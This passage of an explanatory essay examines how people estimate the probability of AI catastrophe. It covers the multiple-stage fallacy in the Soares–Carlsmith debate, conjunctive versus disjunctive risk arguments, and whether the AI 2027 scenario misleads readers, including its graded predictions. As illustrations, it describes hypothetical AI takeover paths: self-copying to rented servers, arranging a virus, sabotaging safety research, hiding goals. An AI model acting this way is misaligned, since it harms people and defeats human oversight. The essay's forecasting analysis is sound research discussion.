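The third is that people prefer middling probabilities, so listing more steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspected that this explained most of Carlsmith's result. Someone who gives each step about 50% ends up near 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six. Soares noticed the same tendency in himself. His quick estimates multiplied to 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

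Carlsmith had tried to check for this by shortening his argument to three steps, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This was a weak check because he had tried to keep his figures consistent between the two versions.

A preference for middling numbers makes the product too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely. In Costello and Watts's noise model, with an error rate of 10%, people on average estimate a 95% chance as 86% and a 10% chance as 18%. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product should be 74%, but the estimates give 40%, which helps skeptics. If three steps each have a true probability of 10%, the product should be 0.1%, but the estimates give about 0.6%, which works against them.

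There is also little evidence that multiplying stages usually misleads people. Replacing Silver's last two stages with the market's 74% would raise his original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.6%. The rest of any error would have to be in the first four stages, and a win doesn't prove those estimates wrong, because unlikely candidates sometimes win. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that a low initial estimate "might not have been crazy".

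Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said he had already estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing had gone wrong at earlier steps. Some commenters objected that the word "fallacy" let people dismiss an argument without identifying a mistake in it. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, who said its top forecasters used this method "all the time".

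Yudkowsky recommended never estimating a conclusion's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, but his three criticisms don't justify going that far. The multiplication rule is true, and someone who uses correct conditional probabilities for necessary steps will get the right answer. Carlsmith also pointed out that an argument with very few steps, or a direct guess at the conclusion's probability, can hide how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true.

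### Which side needs everything to go right

Soares's more basic objection was that Carlsmith had applied the conjunctions to the wrong outcome. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires all of its conditions. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several failures is enough to cause catastrophe. The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as its examples of the two types.

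To show how much this matters, Soares imagined an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to be modest might assign these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

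Carlsmith had also stated his argument in terms of survival, but Soares thought this version didn't help. In it, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of the conditions for catastrophe fails, so giving each failure a 50% chance makes survival look almost certain. Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare a list of everything catastrophe requires with a list of everything survival requires.

*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) gives a much longer list of conditions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can.) In his view, there has to be a way to use AI to make the world safe, and a leading organization has to know it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organization's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under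 pressure, and its staff mustn't leak the technology. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

The list is open to the same three criticisms as Silver's, and Soares anticipated the first. He agreed that the items are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities, and adding items can't push it below the chance that humanity is much more competent than he expects. He also accepted that some items can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution makes careful management less important. But he saw little sign of such competence in the world, and cited the US government's response to COVID-19.

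So Soares's confidence comes mostly from a low opinion of human institutions, and the length of his list adds little to it. A commenter, titotal, pointed out another premise, that an early AI that turned against people would defeat them. Soares treated this as nearly certain but did not list it. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied with reasons to believe it, such as how quickly AI had surpassed human players at Go.

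MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives a disjunctive argument for a related claim, that AI able to do scientific and technical work could quickly outperform humans. It lists advantages such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which could be enough. Adding advantages to the list can therefore make the claim more probable. But the claim is only one part of the case for catastrophe, and a longer list doesn't make the AI more likely to want to harm anyone.

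Long lists can also mislead pessimists. In the dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a pessimist says that two dozen things will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, so engineers can't get them all right on the first attempt. The other character asks whether this is another multiple-stage fallacy. If the true chance of success were 90%, someone who divided it into 24 independent parts and gave each a 95% chance would get only 29%. Reaching 90% would require giving each part about 99.6%, which sounds reckless. She compares the pessimist's argument to saying that an image generator can't work because it would have to get hands, birds and color combinations right separately. Image generators learn many of these things together, but that doesn't show that AI safety problems would be solved together too.

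*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar error that people make when they add up paths to disaster. If the ten stories at the start of this section each had a true chance of 0.5%, the total would be 5%. Someone who gave each story 2% would get 20%, and no single estimate would look unreasonable. Tetlock's experts made this kind of mistake with Canada's possible futures.

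People can describe any set of conditions as "conjunctive" or "disjunctive", so those labels don't settle the dispute. If catastrophe requires six things, people avoid it when any one of them fails to happen, just as catastrophe follows from any one failure if survival requires ten things. The dispute is over whether those things are really required, and anyone who claims they are needs to show that.

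Carlsmith raised this problem with Soares's three requirements. He thought humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with less competent researchers if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all three things are necessary, and an 80% chance of survival if they aren't. Then, if the two questions are independent,

P(survival) = 0.5 × 22.5% + 0.5 × 80% = about 51%.

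That is more than twice the original 22.5%. Most of the difference comes from doubting the original calculation's assumption that the list is necessary.

Carlsmith defended his own list in the same way. He argued that almost any story about power-seeking AI causing an existential catastrophe includes enormous damage and a loss of human control, so those steps don't exclude many paths. He was less sure that this was true of the steps about incentives and the difficulty of alignment, but he didn't think most of the danger came from cases where one of them failed. This is a better defense than pointing to the number of steps, but Lifland's objection still applies. People considering whether a particular system would take over may forget that avoiding a catastrophe requires everyone who could build a dangerous system to refrain from doing so for a long time.

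### Which details to discount

Adding a detail can make a story less likely without changing the chance of its outcome. In a hypothetical story, an AI run by a Californian company copies itself onto rented servers in 2031, pays a laboratory to make a virus, and takes control from humans during the resulting panic. The story comes true only if every detail does, but an AI could also take control in another place or year, or without a virus. Any AI takeover requires an AI that is able to take control and tries to, and people who fail to stop it.

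For any detail D and outcome O,

P(O) = P(D) × P(O given D) + P(not D) × P(O given not D).

If the outcome can't happen without D, the second part is zero, and the probability of the outcome is proportional to that of D. A reader who halves their estimate of the probability that people will fail to stop the AI should also halve their estimate for a takeover, if nothing else changes. If D is only an illustration, the outcome is equally likely with or without it, so doubts about D shouldn't change the estimate. A reader who learns that the Californian company has closed can reject the story, but has no reason to think a takeover is less likely if other companies pose the same risk.

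Adding a detail lowers the probability of the full story, whether or not the outcome requires that detail. The story's probability is multiplied by the detail's probability given the rest of the story. Yudkowsky's 2007 advice about burdensome details is therefore sound for stories, but it applies fully to the outcome only when the detail is necessary.

Many details fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI could get someone to make a suitable virus. If the chance of a takeover is 50% if the AI could do this and 10% if it couldn't, the total chance is 18%. A reader who then learns that no such virus is possible should rule out the paths to takeover that relied on it and keep the rest, which lowers the total to 10%.

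A detail can also be an example of something the outcome requires. A takeover doesn't need a virus, but it does need some way to overcome human resistance. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how many ways there are. Carlsmith said that without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking, he found it harder to tell stories in which AI gains overwhelming power by other means, such as persuasion or seizing conventional weapons. Soares thought the possibilities also included hacking human minds directly and exploiting unknown physics. A reader who doubts only nanotechnology should subtract the probability of the paths that depend on it. If every method they examine seems unworkable, they have reason to doubt that any method would work, and should lower their estimate of a takeover by more.

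## Do detailed AI scenarios mislead their readers?

A detailed AI story can mislead readers if they think the story itself is likely, or if it raises their estimate of the outcome by more than its evidence justifies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' story *AI 2027* (2025) is useful for examining both dangers because they have explained what they meant by it and have since graded its predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's drafts to make them more engaging.

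In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating its own programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's staff later find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI.

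### What the authors claim for the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their "goal is predictive accuracy", but also that they are depicting "one of many possible futures". Co-author Eli Lifland explained how these fit together in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (*50*, 2026). He said they wanted the story to be "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". On the biggest questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, they tried to pick the most likely answer. They filled in the rest knowing that many of the details were unlikely.

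Lifland didn't give the whole story a probability, but some of his other estimates set an upper limit. The authors had to choose specific goals for the AI, and he recalled giving their choice perhaps 10% or 20%. By the conjunction rule, the race ending can't be more probable than that one detail. Lifland also thinks a misaligned AI would probably not kill all humans, although many of the authors put the chance near 50% when they wrote the story. If 50% also applies to an AI with the story's goals, these two details alone cap the race ending's probability at 10%.

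Kokotajlo's estimate for the outcome is far higher. The Turkish newspaper article *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (Sözcü, 2026) reports that he sees about a 70% chance of catastrophe, such as human extinction, if AI development continues on its current course. He can believe this and still think the story very unlikely, since many other stories could also end badly. A reader who confuses the two could assign the 70% to the story, or dismiss the outcome because the story seems far-fetched.

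The date in the title also needs careful reading. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly. When the story came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but that AGI would more likely than not arrive later. For example, someone might give 18% to 2027, 10% to all earlier years combined, and less than 18% to each later year, which makes 2027 the most likely year but leaves a 72% chance that AGI arrives after it.

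Kokotajlo had earlier written a story alone, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which described each year from 2022 to 2026. He said that he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his account, and claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a detailed story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they offer it as an illustration and argue that the ending is easier to predict than the path. Readers can therefore give that story a tiny probability without disagreeing with the book's main claim.

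### The case for writing out the details

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that telling the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Lifland's best example is the slowdown ending. The team tried for some time to write a version in which people needed much longer than two or three months to make AI safe and still succeeded, but they couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals the same way, by trying to write a plausible story in which they help, and argues that many would fail.

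Trying to write a story in which a plan succeeds can expose a real gap in the plan. But the result depends on how easily the writer can imagine success, and experiments on judgment give reasons to distrust ease of imagination as a guide to probability. Someone who knew more about arms control, for example, might have found a way for a long pause to work. Failing to write such a story is a good reason to examine the plan more closely, but only weak evidence that the plan would fail.

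Writing a story in order can also prevent some mistakes. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that most stories are "written backwards" from an ending already chosen. He wrote his account of 2022 first, then wrote 2023 assuming the events of 2022 had happened, and so on. The multiplication rule treats a series of events the same way, so this method avoids the error of judging each stage as if the earlier ones hadn't occurred. *AI 2027* was written in the same way, then thrown out and started again after the draft reached an ending. Its slowdown branch, however, was written to show a hopeful ending, so it is more open to Kokotajlo's complaint.

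Lifland pointed out a less obvious problem with choosing the most likely event at every step. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that nothing strange will happen. But an author who makes that guess every month will write a story that is too uneventful. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one strange event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A realistic story should therefore probably include a surprise, even though whichever one the author picks is unlikely to occur.

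In Tversky and Kahneman's terms, this means writing a representative history instead of the most probable one. That is a sensible way to show what the future might be like, but it can mislead readers because they may judge how probable a story is by how typical it seems.

Detail also makes predictions easier to check. Almost any outcome would fit a vague forecast that AI will transform society, but a forecast with dates and numbers can turn out to be wrong. A detailed forecast can also prompt critics to make specific predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* called the story's predictions "way off" and predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. The authors had hoped for more responses like this and offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote.

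The last argument is that people without a story may underestimate the danger. Kokotajlo later commented on his 2021 post that many readers who expected transformative AI to be more than 20 years away had probably thought his account of 2026 "seems about right". He thought they hadn't noticed that these events would soon lead to an AI takeover, which he had described in an unpublished draft for 2027. If he was right about those readers, they gave too little weight to an outcome whose causes they found believable, which is the same kind of mistake that the Poland experiment may have revealed. But he was guessing about their reactions, and "about right" might have meant only that the story was plausible.

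### The case against

The authors wanted the story to affect how people feel about the future. Lifland said that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and Alexander hoped that it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible". When Jasmine Sun interviewed Kokotajlo, she introduced scenario forecasting as a method for both "truth-seeking and advocacy". These aims can conflict, because a detail that makes a story more convincing helps advocacy even if it makes the story less probable.

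Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests that people can read the story either as a forecast or as speculative fiction that "attempts to convince its reader" of its authors' view of the world, and recommends reading it both ways. The danger is that a reader who enjoys it as fiction may remember it as a forecast. But the fact that a story is well written isn't evidence that its forecast is bad, and the review doesn't show that anyone was misled.

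There is better evidence that some readers misunderstood the date. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and had considered 2027 the most likely year. Lifland said that people had focused on the timeline more than the authors expected, partly because of the title, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median estimate. It's hard to blame the story's detail alone, since a less detailed report also titled *AI 2027* might have caused the same confusion.

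Using one main story may also narrow the futures readers consider. In 2020, Brookings warned about anchoring on a single scenario, and the Centre for Future Generations contrasts Kokotajlo's 2021 story with sets of scenarios that branch in several directions, such as Shell's energy scenarios. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because its authors worried that a single one would make them look too confident. But both endings share the same story through most of 2027, including rapid progress and the theft by China. A reader who carefully compares them may still never consider a future in which progress is slow or China is far behind.

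Critics also object that the scenarios need too much to go right for the AI. One commenter on *What 2026 looks like* wrote that events escalated too fast and that the story "requires the plan going perfectly the first time". Kokotajlo replied that it didn't, and asked why the commenter thought so. This is again a disagreement about which steps are necessary. If an AI could fail once and try again, a long list of steps is much less of an obstacle than it looks.

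The discussion that followed shows how easily a detail can distract people. Kokotajlo had mentioned that AI might build Dyson swarms, huge numbers of solar collectors around the sun, within about eight years. The commenter thought this practically impossible, and others argued about thermodynamics and how long it would take to dismantle Mercury. An AI doesn't need a Dyson swarm to take control from people, so readers would have learned little about the main danger even if the argument had been settled.

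Most of the objections to the group's timeline model are separate from the question of whether detail misleads readers. The blogger titotal found faults in the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates, and Lifland accepted some of them and changed the model, but he rejected titotal's broader doubts about the value of such exercises. Faults in the model would give readers a wrong date even if the group published it as a table with no story, and fixing them all wouldn't stop a vivid story from making readers too confident.

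Kokotajlo challenged those who might later criticize his 2021 story to produce their own story from the same year that was just as detailed and more accurate. That's a fair way to compare forecasters' skill, but it doesn't answer a critic who says the story was improbable. If every story with that much detail has less than a 1% chance of coming true, the critic can be right that all of them are improbable without having a more accurate one.

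### How accurate the story has been

In the 2021 story, Kokotajlo correctly predicted some major developments, including American limits on chip exports. Alexander noted that these limits came in 2022, not in 2024 as in the story, that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and that a predicted rise in AI propaganda hadn't happened.

AI Futures Project began grading its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The overall figure was about 65%, but the results for individual predictions varied a great deal.

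| What the story has for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% by the middle of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Rivals three to nine months behind the leading company | A gap of zero to two months between the top American companies |

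The authors calculated the overall figure by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If they had counted each prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The length of programming task that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of their model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. The authors graded themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of their results so that others could check them.

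Later in 2026 the group raised the overall figure to roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may have come from dropping older predictions from the count, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also reported clear misses. For example, China didn't seem to have merged its AI projects in the way the story describes.

The newest comparison is much more favorable to the story. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November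 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

If METR is right, the story was closer to events than the authors' own model, which supports their claim that stories can prevent a failure of imagination. But this is one measure at one company, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed was anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. In February the authors had judged that a closely related measure, how much AI was speeding up software research, was behind schedule. The later comparison doesn't change the grades for the other predictions.

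### Why the pace doesn't show whether readers were right

The race and slowdown endings share the same events in 2025 and 2026. Even if every prediction for those years had come true on time, that wouldn't have shown which ending was more likely. Two readers could have expected the same benchmark scores even if one finished the story 90% sure of human extinction and the other 10% sure.

Faster progress can still be some evidence of danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. They also think progress as fast as the story's is 60% likely if there is going to be a catastrophe and 45% likely if there isn't. After seeing progress that fast, they should give a catastrophe

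(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 25%.

The increase is small because rapid progress is common in both kinds of future. If the reader had already raised their estimate from 20% to 60% because the story felt real, accurate predictions about revenue wouldn't justify the jump.

The authors' forecasts also changed while the story stayed the same. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when they published the story and later moved to about 2030. In November 2026, all the authors who updated their forecasts expected that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. A reader who settled on 2027 at the start and ignored everything since would now roughly agree with them, but could still have been far too confident originally.

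Grades like these measure the accuracy of the story's predictions. To find out whether it misled readers, researchers need to compare what readers believe after reading it with what they believed before, or with what similar people who haven't read it believe.

### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that used news headlines rather than detailed scenarios. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about the immediate harms.

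Hoes and Gilardi studied whether discussion of long-term AI risks makes people less alert to present ones. In the University of Zurich's account of the work, Hoes said that this was "not automatically" happening. In the experiments, even reading a headline could raise concern about catastrophe. But a headline contains very little detail, and the groups read about different subjects, so we can't tell from the increase what a long chain of events would add.

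Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories about extinction often fail to get the public involved in AI policy because people avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and don't see how the subject relates to them. They say messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and they support their argument with tests of different messages. Their results suggest that a frightening story may put people off instead of persuading them. But people can think extinction quite likely and still do nothing about it, so a lack of engagement doesn't show how likely they think it is.

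Neither study compares people who read a detailed scenario with people who are told only its outcome. The closest evidence is still the older research on forecasts, such as the experiment on Poland and Tetlock's exercises with political experts. That research gives some reason to expect that a story like *AI 2027* would raise readers' estimates, but it can't show by how much, or whether the new estimates would be worse.

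### A study that could settle more of the question

Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and ask everyone how likely AI is to take control from humans by 2040. One group would see only that question, with a clear definition of what counts. Another would also see a plain list of possible causes, such as the theft of a powerful model, a race between countries and an AI that hides its goals. The last group would read the race ending of *AI 2027*, edited to contain the same causes as the list. The researchers would credit the list and the story to the same people, since trust in the source can reasonably change an estimate.

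Half of the story's readers, again chosen at random, would also estimate the chance that all of its main events will happen. The others wouldn't get this question, because it might make them notice the difference between the story and its outcome.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The list and the story raise estimates of the outcome equally | People had overlooked some of the causes, or overreacted to seeing them named |
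| The story raises estimates more than the list does | The way the authors tell the story adds to its effect |
| The story lowers estimates | The details make the outcome seem far-fetched |
| The same readers give the story a higher probability than the outcome | They have broken the conjunction rule |

Suppose the average estimates were 10% for the question alone, 18% with the list and 30% with the story. The list would account for eight points of the increase and the storytelling for the other 12. Those 12 points would be the strongest sign that the story had misled people, because the story named no causes that weren't in the list. A defender could reply that the story showed how the causes fit together, which a list can't do. The researchers could test that reply by giving another group an explanation of the same connections without characters or scenes.

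The study would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference (0.2 standard deviations) between two groups. That is practical, given the size of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Another group could read both endings, to test Lifland's concern that a single ending would make the authors seem too confident. The researchers should also ask everyone again a month later, since a vivid story might have a strong but brief effect.

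None of this would show which group's estimate was closest to the truth. To test that, researchers should also ask everyone about 20 questions whose answers can be checked within a year, on subjects such as benchmark scores, company revenue and new laws. They could score each answer by the square of its error, so that lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.8², or 0.64, and someone who gives it 30% scores 0.09. If the story's readers gave higher estimates for a takeover and also scored worse than the others, that would be evidence that the story misled them. If they scored better, they probably learned something from it.

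Even good scores would only partly answer the long-term question. Epoch AI, a research organization that has scored forecasts of AI progress in 2025, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But it also points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores mean. So the study could find that the story made people better at predicting next year's AI without establishing whether it made them too worried about a takeover.
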